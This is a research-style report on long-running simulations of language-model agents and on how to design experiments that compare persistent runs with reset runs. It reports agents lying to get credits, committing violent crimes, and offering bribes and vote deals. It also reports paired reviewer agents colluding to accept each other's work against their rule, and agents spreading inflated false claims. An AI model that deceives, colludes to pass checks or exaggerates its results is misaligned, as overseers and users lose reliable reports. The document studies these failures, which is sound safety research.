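Violence alone doesn't explain which agents survived. Agents in this world die only when they run out of energy or the others vote to remove them, so a punch can't kill directly. The Grok agents all died within four days. They committed 4.6 crimes per agent per day (183/40), counting every agent as alive for all four days. The Gemini agents' rate was also 4.6 (683/150), and all of them survived.

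Theft may have made more difference. According to Avaz's *Užasavajuća simulacija otkrila pravu istinu*, a Bosnian news report, 71 of the Grok world's crimes were thefts. Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* gives 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts for the Gemini world, which leaves 65 thefts. Theft was therefore about four times as common per agent per day in the Grok world. But stealing only moves credits from one agent to another, so it can't explain why everyone died.

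The agents' failure to look after their own basic needs probably contributed to the collapses. One Grok agent held about 15 credits while telling others that it was dying and needed one more, and it never recharged. Akkil and colleagues count this as a confirmed deception. The plea was misleading, but an agent that starves while holding credits may be incompetent as well as dishonest. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes and still died within seven days because they didn't take the actions they needed to survive. An investigator can test whether such a collapse is social by running one agent alone in the town with enough credits to live on. If it still starves, other agents are not the cause.

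The mixed world's Gini coefficient looks the highest, but it describes only three survivors. The coefficient can reach 0.90 among ten agents but only 0.67 among three. Holdings of 0, 1 and 8 credits would give 0.59, and a single gift or theft could change the figure greatly. A figure from the last day also can't show entrenched dominance.

The Claude world had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions. Typically, an agent told several others that it had no credits and would soon shut down, when transfer records showed that it still had some. Akkil and colleagues set aside another 11 cases in which Claude agents spread false claims as part of declared experiments. The 29 confirmed deceptions are individual messages from only about six episodes. Claude agents also lived longer, which gave them more time to deceive. Their rate was 0.12 confirmed deceptions per agent per day, compared with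 at least 0.10 in the Grok world. These figures show that an absence of violence doesn't guarantee honesty, but they are weak evidence that Claude agents were the least honest.

### The same model in different company

Akkil and colleagues use the term *normative drift* for changes in an agent's behaviour that come from the norms of the agents around it. Their main evidence comes from comparing the percentage of each model's actions that were violations in the uniform and mixed worlds.

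| Model | Uniform world | Mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Two of the ten agents in the mixed world, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of its 237 violations. Both used Gemini, but so did the conflict mediator, Anchor, which committed only three. The violation rates for Flora, Mira and Anchor were 7.8, 3.1 and 0.6 percent. These differences are much larger than the drop in Gemini's rate between its two worlds, from 5.3 to 4.2 percent, so that drop is weak evidence about the influence of the other models.

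Grok's fall is much larger, but it has more than one explanation. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a mostly law-abiding population restrained the Grok agents. But violence in the Grok world was often retaliation, and three Grok agents among seven others would start fewer chains of retaliation even if their own norms had not changed. They also held only three of the ten jobs. The released logs allow a fairer comparison of Grok agents in the same job, such as the intelligence specialist, which Grok controlled in both the Grok world and the mixed world.

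The increase among Claude agents comes from a single quarrel. On day 10, after Flora had burned down its home and the library twice each, the risk researcher Kade threatened Flora once and robbed it twice. Kade committed no other violations in 4,122 actions in the mixed world, and none in 1,826 actions in the Claude world. At its mixed-world rate, Kade would have had about a 26 percent chance of committing none in the Claude world. The other nine Claude agents also committed no violations, which makes the contrast somewhat stronger.

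The company post suggests that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from their peers, but Kade attacked only the agent that had attacked it, which could have been retaliation. An investigator could tell retaliation from learning by moving a saved copy of Kade into a peaceful world. If the copy robbed agents that had not harmed it, it would have learned a new norm.

### Whether it took fifteen days

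Emergence World's main selling point is that it shows what short tests cannot. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the researchers think agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. However, the Grok agents began punching one another within hours.

| Event | When it happened | A shorter test that might show it |
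|---|---|---|
| Violence among Grok agents | Within hours | One day from a fresh start |
| Twelve laws in the Claude world | First day | One day from a fresh start |
| Deaths of all Grok agents | Within four days | A start with low energy |
| Deaths of all GPT-5-mini agents | Within seven days | A start with low energy |
| Kade's retaliation | Day 10 | A start just after the fires |
| Signs of deception in the Claude world | From the tenth date in the log | A start from a saved late state |

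The Claude world provides the best case for a long run. A language model searched its logs for misconduct and flagged no messages from the first nine dates, but 29 from the last eight. Those messages came from about six episodes. If each episode had been equally likely to fall on any of the 17 dates, all six would have fallen in the last eight only about 1 percent of the time. A one-week test would have missed the episodes, and repeating that test might not have caught them either.

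Something had probably built up by then. For the declared experiments, it may have been the laws and culture of the Claude world, which rewarded agents for testing claims. But this evidence comes from one run, and the search may have missed earlier lies.

Akkil and colleagues say that the worlds' broad outcomes were essentially fixed within the first week, which weakens the argument for running them for fifteen days. This claim fits some worlds better than others. The company post associates the mixed world's seven deaths with a levelling-off in crime after 8 April, the eleventh date. The labels Akkil and colleagues chose for the outcomes also don't always match their definitions. They define collapse as fewer than half the agents still operating, which fits the mixed and GPT-5-mini worlds as well as Grok's, but they apply the label only to Grok's.

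The mixed world's crime rate may have fallen simply because most of the population was dead. Mira had cast the deciding vote for its own removal, calling this in its diary "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The paper suggests instead that the behaviour had run its course or that the agents had developed some restraint. An investigator should divide each day's crimes by the number of agents still alive before looking for restraint.

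Fifteen days was also too short to study turnover, because no newcomers entered any of the worlds and the populations could only stay the same size or shrink.

### Agents that stop acting

In a long run, an agent can become inactive for reasons unrelated to the other agents. MerchantBench, the online-store test in which each agent works alone, measures how often this happens. Its simulated year has 730 decision windows, two per day. For each run, Shi and colleagues calculated the share of windows in which the agent used at least one tool during its least active 30 days. Human players scored 100 percent, while the averages for the sixteen combinations of model and software ranged from 10.6 to 99.4 percent.

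One agent using Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its store could not recover. It still had useful actions available but took none in 355 of the remaining 523 windows. An agent in *StoreBench* (2026), a similar test, declared its store complete after 185 of 365 windows and stopped.

An agent that seldom acts may still be doing well. The most profitable combination in MerchantBench, Qwen3.7-Max with the Hermes software, was active in only 22.2 percent of windows during its least active month. A simple program that acted in every window finished with less than half as much money. The eight models averaged 53.3 percent more in final assets with Hermes than with a simpler set-up, so an investigator who names only the model hasn't fully described what was tested.

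Inactivity in a population of agents can be mistaken for several of the long-run failures. If four of the ten agents in Emergence World stop acting, no proposal can get the seven votes it needs. The result looks like political deadlock, even if the other six agents agree about everything. Similarly, inactive agents that share a fishery look like careful harvesters, and inactive firms in a market look like victims of a dominant rival.

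Investigators should record each agent's actions per day and restart saved copies of agents that have gone quiet with a neutral reminder. If a reminder is enough to get an agent working again, social pressure is a less likely cause of its inactivity. The operators of the AI Village, a long-running experiment with many agents, added automatic reminders for this reason. One agent there, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had quit 80 minutes early after a series of broken sessions, and only repeated reminders got it working again. Reminders are also interventions, so investigators should report how many each agent received.

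A lot of activity can also hide a failure. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes AI Village agents that took five minutes to turn a proposed scavenger hunt into a worldwide project with buried time capsules and an analytics dashboard. The project failed because it became too complex. In an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, agents expanded a constitution from 200 words to nearly 10,000 and spent more time debating procedure than making policy. Similarly, the 32 articles that Claude agents added to their constitution in Emergence World show that the agents were active, but not necessarily that they governed well.

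### Lost memories and invented facts

The AI Village began with four agents working two hours a day and has grown to 27 agents working eight. Each has its own computer, and they share a chat, email and documents. They pursue a common goal, such as raising money for charity, for one to three weeks at a time. Agents join over time, so the Village has the turnover that Emergence World lacks. But its goals, models and working hours have changed, and Kozobarich compares it to a field site rather than a controlled experiment. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* makes the Village's records available to researchers who apply.

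After every 40 actions, an agent in the Village decides what to add to its memory file, and it summarises the file when it gets too long. A summary may keep a conclusion such as "that issue has been resolved" but drop the doubts about it, and the agent then treats the conclusion as settled. Long records don't solve this, because agents often fail to consult them. Agents have also written guides for newcomers without pointing newcomers to them, so an investigator may mistake a newcomer's failure to retrieve a guide for resistance to a local custom.

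MerchantBench shows how one false memory can change months of behaviour. On day 282, an agent using Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the end of the test as day 285 and stopped restocking its store, although the test had 83 more days to run. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 came to believe that removing weak products would send more customers to the others, although demand for each product was independent. Its range shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. Anyone watching only the number of products would see a steady drift and might look for a social or economic cause.

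A mistake can become a shared belief among several agents. AI Village agents once imagined a shared document and spent a day looking for it. When humans told them it didn't exist, the agents thought the humans were trying to deceive them. They took the long search and many discussions of the document in their logs as evidence that it was real.

In another case, agents playing a game in which any of them might be a saboteur voted out one that had suffered a technical fault. The next day, an administrator confirmed that the fault was genuine. The agents kept to their decision, and one later recorded in its memory that the agent they voted out had falsely claimed technical problems. An outside reader of that memory would mistake a software failure for deception.

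A false claim can also grow as agents repeat it. The Village agents offered the charity Heifer International a tool for checking eligibility for benefits, and received a polite rejection that was probably automatic. They recorded the reply as a sign of support. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

Emergence World may contain a similar error that began with the platform. Agents in the mixed world proposed creating a new agent called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The surviving agents spent days preparing for Lux's arrival and published a welcome letter. Akkil and colleagues later checked the agents' claims and listed the invention of Lux as misinformation. But the agents had some reason to believe in Lux, because the town hall had marked their proposal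 as implemented.

To distinguish social failures from such faults, an investigator needs a record of the world that agents can't edit. At regular intervals, the investigator can ask saved copies of the agents about basic facts, such as the date, the rules and who is alive, and compare their answers with the record. If a population splits into hostile camps soon after its members start disagreeing about the date, the investigator should repair their memory first.

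### Classifiers that count too much

No one can read every action in a long run. Akkil and colleagues had 70,489 actions, so they gave the whole log to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for misconduct. The model's totals were much higher than the number of crimes the agents had committed.

| World | Crimes in the company post | Actions the classifier flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 29 |
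| Gemini | 683 | 1,018 |
| Mixed | 352 | 600 |
| Grok | 183 | 414 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 23 |

The two columns measure different things, because the classifier also checked for deception. It also counted failed attempts at crimes, and sometimes counted the same crime again when an agent mentioned it later. An agent that robbed someone and wrote about it in its diary could therefore be counted as committing two thefts. Akkil and colleagues recognised this problem and did not use these totals as their measure of crime.

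They checked all 81 deception flags against the records of credits, votes and other actions. They confirmed 39, set aside 11 as declared experiments, rejected 14 and could not verify 17. Some of the false alarms were true reports of theft or arson that the classifier mistook for fabrications. This mistake makes a violent world look more dishonest than it is, because agents there have more crimes to report.

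Offers can also be mistaken for completed deals. Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes, but across all five worlds, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two exchanges of votes for favours and no completed bribes. Checking flagged actions doesn't reveal those the classifier missed. The classifier received at most 300 characters of detail for each action, and it may have classified actions in the Gemini world differently because it is also a Gemini model.

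### From the paper to the press

Press reports generally repeat the company's figures accurately but omit its qualifications. Fortune (2026) describes worlds run by Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, and reports no crimes in Claude's and 183 crimes followed by extinction in Grok's. Akkil and colleagues say these results do not rank the companies' best models, but readers could easily take them that way. Gizmodo points out that the published account did not seem to define a crime, which the paper does. Gizmodo also wrongly says that the Claude world passed 98 percent of its proposals. That figure is the share of votes in favour.

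An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026) credits both Claude and Gemini with keeping order. All the Gemini agents survived, but their world had more crimes than any other.

The paper and the company post also differ by 115 in their crime counts for the mixed world, and the paper lists 28 arsons for Flora in one place and 56 in another. With the higher number, Flora and Mira would still account for 92 percent of the violations, so the main pattern is the same whichever is right. The totals are less reliable, and anyone who quotes them should name the source.

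Emergence also has a commercial interest in how people read the results. According to Verdict, it sells businesses autonomous agents and systems for coordinating them. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, who co-wrote the paper, argues that safeguards inside models will never be enough and that agents need an extra layer based on formal verification. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check that software stays within set limits.

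The experiment did not test a formal verification layer. A verified rule could have blocked every arson, but removing the arson tool could have done the same. Verification would have helped less with the Claude agents' false pleas for credits, which they made in ordinary messages. The Claude world had no crimes even without formal verification, although one run can't show that this would last.

No independent team appears to have published a rerun of Emergence World. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* is the closest in method because it uses repeated runs, but its software is different, and its agents communicate through public posts, private messages and group workspaces. It can show that some social patterns recur from run to run, but it cannot confirm that Grok agents would die out again or that Claude agents would start to deceive one another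 in their second week. An exact rerun will become harder as companies retire the models, and Akkil and colleagues plan to identify the closest available successors when that happens.

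## Comparing persistent runs with reset runs

Every world that Akkil and colleagues ran was persistent, so no one can tell from their logs what the same agents would have done with resets. To find out whether persistence caused a failure, an investigator has to run worlds that differ only in what resets and how often.

### An experiment with three separate resets

Suppose every run lasts 100,000 steps and uses the same agents and rules. In the persistent condition, nothing resets. In the other two, the software restores the starting state every 10,000 or every 1,000 steps, which divides the run into 10 or 100 episodes. The investigator records when the failure first occurs in each condition.

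A reset can restore the world, the agents' memories, the population's membership, or any combination of these. The full experiment tests all seven kinds of reset at two intervals, plus a persistent condition with no reset, for a total of 15 conditions. A smaller version uses one interval and has five conditions: no reset, a reset of each thing alone, and a reset of all three.

Some items could belong in more than one group. Wealth, laws and written texts can count as part of the world, but an investigator studying entrenched dominance should reset them separately from the land. In the million-step grid world, agents inherit their neural networks, so restoring the original members also erases what the population has learned, and no design can separate the effects of these two changes.

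The table shows how each reset should change the failure rate under different explanations.

| Explanation | Reset the world | Reset memories | Reset membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage builds up in the world | Fewer failures | No change | No change |
| Grudges, agreements or false beliefs build up | No change | Fewer failures | Fewer failures, if the restored members have no memories |
| Selection or copying changes the population | No change | No change | Fewer failures |
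| Damage and selection reinforce each other | Fewer failures | No change | Fewer failures |
| Every step carries the same risk | No change | No change | No change |

The failure rate should be the same at every reset interval if the hazard is constant. If the hazard rises in proportion to the world's age, the failure rate should fall as resets become more frequent, for example from 63 percent without resets to 9.5 percent with ten episodes and 1 percent with 100. A failure that becomes more common with shorter intervals and happens just before each reset is probably a response to the expected reset.

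Resetting agents' memory may change how they behave. *The Memory Curse* (2026), a study of repeated social dilemmas, found that longer recall made cooperation collapse for some combinations of model and game, while others stayed highly cooperative. It links the collapses to defensive reasoning based on past rounds.

### Other ways a reset can change behaviour

Agents may learn to expect resets. If ruined land keeps recovering, agents that remember the recoveries have less reason to protect it, so the resets could cause overharvesting. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) describes two precautions from experiments on single agents. Some resets came at random, with the same average frequency as the fixed ones, so an agent could not predict when they would come. The learning algorithm also excluded the jump back to the start, so the agent did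 not learn to value being reset. Language-model agents may still notice the resets, and an investigator should search their notes for signs that they expect them.

Resets should happen on a schedule, not in response to the condition of the world. As *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) points out, predefined resets make learning easier by removing bad states from which an agent can't recover. If every collapse triggered a reset, the agents would never have to act in a collapsed world.

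Resets also affect how well agents learn. In experiments by Sharma and colleagues, long intervals between resets destabilised the algorithm's estimates of future reward, so a population trained without resets might fail because its agents are less competent. An investigator can check this by swapping agents at the end of the runs, putting agents trained with resets into copies of the late persistent world and agents from the persistent world into fresh ones. If both groups fail only in the late world, the cause is the state of that world. If only the agents from the persistent world fail, and they also fail in fresh worlds, the cause is something they learned.

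Erasing what agents have learned can hide a failure if the agents never become skilled enough to produce it. *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (2023) tested resets of a single agent's neural network and found that very frequent resets hurt performance because the network had no time to recover. Similarly, a population that is reset too often might avoid an arms race only because its agents never learn to fight. The investigator should therefore confirm that agents regain basic skills well before the next reset.

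The persistent runs need a control for interruptions. Whenever the other runs reset, the software should save the persistent world, shut it down and reload it unchanged. If this changes the failure rate, the restart is affecting the agents in an unintended way.

### The closest existing experiment

No published study appears to have compared persistent runs with reset runs in a population of agents. Sharma and colleagues varied the reset interval, but only for single agents. The grid-world study removed resets but did not run a version that kept them.

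The closest experiment tested memory and membership in pairs of language-model agents. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) had two agents check each other's work on a series of coding tasks. Under the rule, an agent could accept its partner's work only on the basis of the complete log. Logs ran from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but messages could hold only 200, so rejecting was the only verdict that followed the rule. Accepting usually earned more.

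Once both agents had accepted in two episodes, Cahyono saved the pair's history and resumed it several times under different conditions, mostly for five episodes each. The experiment used 15 histories from each of three models. The table shows the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change at the saved point | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
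| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops, private reflections deleted | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reward stops, reasons for verdicts deleted | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward stops, past chat deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stops, one agent's memory wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

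Wiping one agent's memory, effectively making it a newcomer, ended joint acceptance only because the newcomer kept rejecting. The agent that kept its memory still accepted in 73, 99 and 56 percent of its verdicts for the three models. When the reward continued, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs with one experienced agent, compared with 2 of 15 runs in which both agents started fresh. For Gemini, it returned in 13 of 15 and 4 of 15 runs, respectively. DeepSeek pairs colluded again in every run, whether one or both agents started fresh.

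This is good evidence that memory can preserve a failure when a group's members change. But Cahyono's pairs had no physical world to damage, and the experiment did not vary how often resets happened. It also included only pairs that had begun colluding within ten episodes, and Cahyono notes that pairs that took longer to start might stop more easily.

### Checking that a reset is complete

A partial reset can easily be mistaken for a full one. When one part of the memory was deleted, collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part. An investigator who cleared only the private reflections might have concluded that memory was unimportant. Gemini pairs that had made an explicit agreement in their chat colluded in 96 percent of episodes after the chat was deleted, compared with 22 percent for Gemini pairs that had made no such agreement. Cahyono suggests that the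 pairs with an agreement had restated it elsewhere, for example in the reasons for their verdicts.

An investigator can begin by comparing the state after a reset with the saved starting state, item by item. A full memory reset for reinforcement learners covers network weights, stored experience, the internal settings of the learning algorithm, and any running averages used to scale observations. For language-model agents, it covers notes, summaries, messages, files and tools they have made. A world reset must also remove anything the agents left in shared documents or outside accounts.

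Another check is to plant a harmless, unique phrase in each store before the reset and search for it afterwards. If the phrase turns up in an agent's message, some channel survived the reset. Its absence is weaker evidence that the reset worked, because an agent may remember the phrase without mentioning it.

The investigator should also compare reset agents' behaviour with that of agents that have never been in the world. After the reward stopped, pairs whose memories Cahyono had wiped never accepted together, and neither did 15 pairs per model that had never received the reward. This comparison can reveal leftovers that nobody thought to list, but not what a model learned about a well-known game in its original training, since both groups share that knowledge.

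Parallel runs must also be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had shared messages and files.

### How many runs are enough

A long run counts as one sample, no matter how many steps or agents it includes. Three of the five grid-world runs collapsed, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 15 to 95 percent.

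A clean record from a few runs is also weak evidence. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives an upper bound on the rate:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If five independent runs show no failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the probability of failure per run is 45 percent. It takes 29 runs without a failure to bring the bound below 10 percent and 299 to bring it below 1 percent.

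Comparing two conditions is harder still. Suppose three of five persistent runs fail and none of five reset runs do. If resets made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in six. An 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 60 to 30 percent requires roughly 40 to 50 runs in each condition.

Small samples can miss small effects. *DPBench* (2026) tested whether memory helps five language-model agents avoid a deadlock over shared resources. Without memory, 90 percent of 30 runs deadlocked. With a memory of the last three steps, 85 percent of 20 runs deadlocked, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 64 to 95 percent. *DPBench* concludes only that its experiment did not show a benefit. Detecting a true difference of five percentage points at these rates would take nearly 700 runs per condition.

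Matching the runs can reduce the number required. Cahyono compared conditions within each saved history using a *sign test*, which counts the histories in which collusion rose and those in which it fell, ignoring ties. If an intervention has no effect, a rise and a fall are equally likely. Deleting GPT-6-Luna's reasons for its verdicts lowered collusion in 13 of 15 histories, which would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0018). When the same model was told that the reward had stopped, collusion fell in only eight, which could easily be chance (p = 0.11).

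### Runs that end before they fail

Counting failures ignores when they happened, and some runs stop before they have had time to fail. Statisticians call such a run *censored*: its failure time is unknown but later than the point at which it stopped. The usual remedy is the *Kaplan-Meier curve*, which estimates the chance of surviving past each time $t$:

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

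At each failure time $t_i$, $d_i$ is the number of runs that fail and $n_i$ is the number still under observation just before. Suppose that, of five runs, three fail at steps 200, 500 and 800, and two stop without failing at steps 600 and 1,000. Survival falls to 80 percent at the first failure (4/5) and 60 percent at the second (× 3/4). Only two runs are under observation just before step 800, so survival falls to 30 percent at the third failure (× 1/2). Counting the run that stopped at step 600 as a survivor would give 40 percent, and leaving it out would give 25 percent.

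*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) uses Greenwood's formula to measure the uncertainty of such curves. The curve here is only a rough estimate because there are so few runs. At step 800, the formula gives a standard error of 24 percentage points, so a simple 95 percent interval would run from below zero to 77 percent.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, provides a far larger example. It reports 84,540 trajectories in which a language-model agent could take one marshmallow at any time or wait 20 steps for two. Roughly one agent in six took the marshmallow early. The others reached the end, so their trajectories are censored at step 20. Because most agents did not fail within 20 steps, the median failure time and the agents' behavior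 after step 20 cannot be determined from these data.

The combined curve drops sharply at the first step, when 6.2 percent of agents gave in, and then declines slowly. The curves for individual models do not all follow this pattern. Risk stayed low throughout for GPT-4o-mini and Claude-3-Haiku, but Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small-2505 had a second period of high risk near the end. Anyone who looked only at the combined curve would miss these late failures. There are also fewer independent samples than trajectories, because some agents could see what their peers had chosen.

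Bogdanov and colleagues also estimated how each condition changed $h_i(t)$, agent $i$'s hazard of giving in at step $t$:

$$\log\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)} = \alpha_t + \mathbf{X}_i^{T}\boldsymbol\beta$$

Here $\alpha_t$ lets the baseline risk vary by step, $\mathbf{X}_i$ contains the agent's conditions, and $\boldsymbol\beta$ contains the effect of each condition. At each step, the odds of giving in were 8.65 times as high for agents playing a child as for agents playing an adult. Seeing other agents' choices made no detectable difference.

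In a reset experiment, $\mathbf{X}_i$ would record what resets and how often. This form of the model assumes that a condition multiplies the odds by the same amount at every step. But if damage has to build up, the persistent and reset worlds should be equally safe at first and then diverge, so the model needs an extra term that lets the effect change with time.

Censoring causes bias unless the runs that stop early would have faced the same risk as those that continue. Investigators violate this condition if they shut down worlds that look hopeless or that have become too expensive because the agents are quarrelling. A world whose agents all starve on day 4 raises a similar problem in a study of entrenched dominance. It can never produce a dominant agent, so starvation should count as a separate outcome.

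The *restricted mean survival time*, the average number of steps without failure up to a chosen limit, is a useful summary when survival curves have different shapes. Bogdanov and colleagues report about 16.5 steps. Yuan and colleagues report the same measure in their GovSim survival scores, as a percentage of twelve rounds. In the pollution scenario, agents using one rival method, which has them infer the intentions behind one another's actions, averaged 8.3 percent, or one round of twelve, with no variation. All 50 games therefore collapsed in the first round, so a one-round test would have revealed the failure.

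### What the full comparison would cost

Small neural agents make a large experiment practical. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* reports a speed of about 20 minutes per 1,000,000 steps. At that speed, fifty runs of 1,000,000 steps in each of five conditions would take about three and a half days if run one after another.

The same 250 runs of Emergence World, each with ten language-model agents for 15 days, would take more than ten years if run one after another. Running them in parallel would save time but not model costs. Simulated time is cheaper. A CoffeeBench run cost $124 on average, so 250 runs would cost about $31,000. For most language-model worlds, investigators will need a cheaper way to reach states late in a run.

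### Seeded starts that agents could reach

Seeded starts work well for studying failures that depend on a few measurable quantities, such as a low stock of fish, large arsenals or one agent's wealth. They are less useful for studying population drift, because a late population can differ from an early one in ways nobody has measured.

A seeded starting state may combine conditions that would never occur together. For example, an investigator who empties most of a fishery but gives the agents blank notes has created scarcity without the quarrels or quotas that would normally come with it. The safest seed is a complete saved state from a long run. A seed built by hand should match several recorded late states on many measures at once. An abrupt change in the first few steps, larger than any in the long runs, suggests that the parts of the seed don't fit together.

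Investigators can also reach late states in stages, seeding each new stage with states that agents produced in the previous one. In the fishery, they would start 100 runs from a full stock of 100 units and save the state of every run in which the stock falls to 75. They would then start 100 more runs from those saved states, save the ones that fall to 50, and repeat the process down to 25. If a tenth of the runs pass each stage, the chance of passing all three is about one in 1,000, and 300 complete runs would have a 74 percent chance of never reaching 25.

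This method depends on choosing a good measure of progress. If resentment causes the collapse and the investigator tracks only fish, the saved states may be no closer to failure. The method also needs some randomness, since identical copies of a deterministic world would all do the same thing.

### Branching from one saved state

Branching means resuming one saved state many times, as Cahyono did. It can help in studying any of the four failures once a long run has come close to one. It is especially good for finding causes because the branches share everything up to the intervention.

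Branches can also show when a failure became likely. Suppose a run fails at step 80,000, and the investigator restarts 20 copies from each of three earlier points. If 10 percent of the copies from step 20,000 fail, 15 percent from step 40,000 and 90 percent from step 60,000, the decisive change probably came between steps 40,000 and 60,000. The same method could test whether the outcomes in Emergence World were settled in the first week, if the investigators could restore the agents' complete state.

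The main risk is mistaking many branches for many histories. With $n$ histories, $m$ branches from each and a correlation $\rho$ between branches of the same history, the data are worth approximately

$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. Five histories with 100 branches each and a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 24 runs, not 500. Cahyono handled this correctly by treating the 45 histories as the samples, although the study includes 1,325 runs. Choosing only histories that have already failed can also make a failure look more common or more durable than it is, so some branches should start from healthy runs.

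### Faster clocks and simpler agents

Running a simulation on faster hardware doesn't change its world, but speeding up the processes inside that world is riskier. In the slow fishery, a harvest of 5.5 units per round empties a full stock in about 80 rounds. Multiplying both the regrowth rate and the harvest by ten produces the same curve, with the collapse at round 8. But agents that need 20 rounds to notice the decline and agree on a quota could save the slow fishery and not the fast one.

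A faster clock works for studying failures that don't depend on how quickly agents learn or negotiate, such as resource depletion by agents with fixed habits. For other failures, investigators should run the world at two or three speeds. If failures become much more common at higher speeds, the agents probably need more time than the faster world allows. Emergence World can't run faster than real time while its agents follow live news and weather.

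Simpler agents can reproduce failures driven by regrowth, births, deaths and inheritance. They can't produce a corrupt vote or a false memory of a document, and their results can mislead even when they appear to behave like language-model agents. Cahyono cites earlier work in which pricing programs trained by a simple form of reinforcement learning stopped colluding when they faced a new rival, because each had adapted to its training partner. The language-model agents in Cahyono's experiment kept colluding with new partners. Testing turnover with only the simpler programs would have suggested that replacing one participant ends collusion.

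An investigator can still run all 15 conditions with the simple agents, find which resets and intervals seem to matter, and repeat only those with language models. If a failure disappears with the simple agents, it remains an open question.

### Early-warning signals

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a sudden change. Because the effects of each disturbance last longer, they accumulate, and the variance of the system's state rises. If a persistent world behaves this way, an investigator might use these signs to detect an approaching failure before it happens.

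In the fishery, suppose the group's harvest $h$ rises gradually towards the sustainable limit of 5 units. A small disturbance to the stock shrinks to 37 percent of its size in

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\sqrt{0.04 - 0.008\,h}}$$

rounds. This takes 8 rounds at a harvest of 3, 11 rounds at 4, and 35 rounds at 4.9. If the random disturbances stay the same size, the variance of the stock grows in proportion, so it is about four and a half times as large at 4.9 as at 3.

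The same approach can show how close an arms race is to running away. In the symmetric example with 10 percent upkeep, extra weapons given to both sides fade with a recovery time of 25 rounds when the reaction is 0.06, 50 rounds at 0.08 and 200 rounds at 0.095. Measuring recovery time doesn't help detect entrenched dominance in the Pólya urn, which has no stable balance to return to, or gradual drift with no tipping point.

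Measuring recovery directly is better than waiting for variance to rise. An investigator can copy the current world, remove a few fish from one copy and see how long the difference lasts. Akkil and colleagues built Emergence World to allow shocks such as sudden scarcity or a malicious agent, so an investigator could in principle repeat a small shock in copies from days 3, 6 and 9. Language-model agents behave differently from run to run, so each test needs several copies with the shock and several without.

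A rise in variance takes many rounds to detect. When recovery takes 35 rounds, successive readings of the stock are so similar that 100 rounds provide only about as much information about variance as three independent readings. The stock may therefore collapse before the rise is clear.

The signals also depend on how the change comes about. The usual theory assumes that conditions change gradually and that random disturbances are small and continuous (Evers, Borsboom and colleagues, 2024, *Early warning signals of complex critical transitions in deterministic dynamics*). GovSim's one-round collapses fit neither assumption, and the pool stays steady before them, so it gives no warning. A fishery whose group takes 5.5 units from the start also falls outside the theory, because it has no stable stock to recover to. Comparing harvest with regrowth is a better test in that case.

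Agents can hide a problem by responding to it. For example, a group that cuts its harvest after every bad round may keep the stock steady until its members can't get by on less. *Early warning signals of regime shifts in coupled human–environment systems* describes early warning signals as little studied where people and their environment affect each other. The signals can also be false alarms, since variance also rises when newcomers behave erratically or when a healthy population goes through booms and crashes. In ecology, the signals have worked consistently in simulations but often poorly in field data. An investigator with logs from several long runs can test a signal before relying on it by counting how often it appeared before a failure and how often it appeared when no failure followed.
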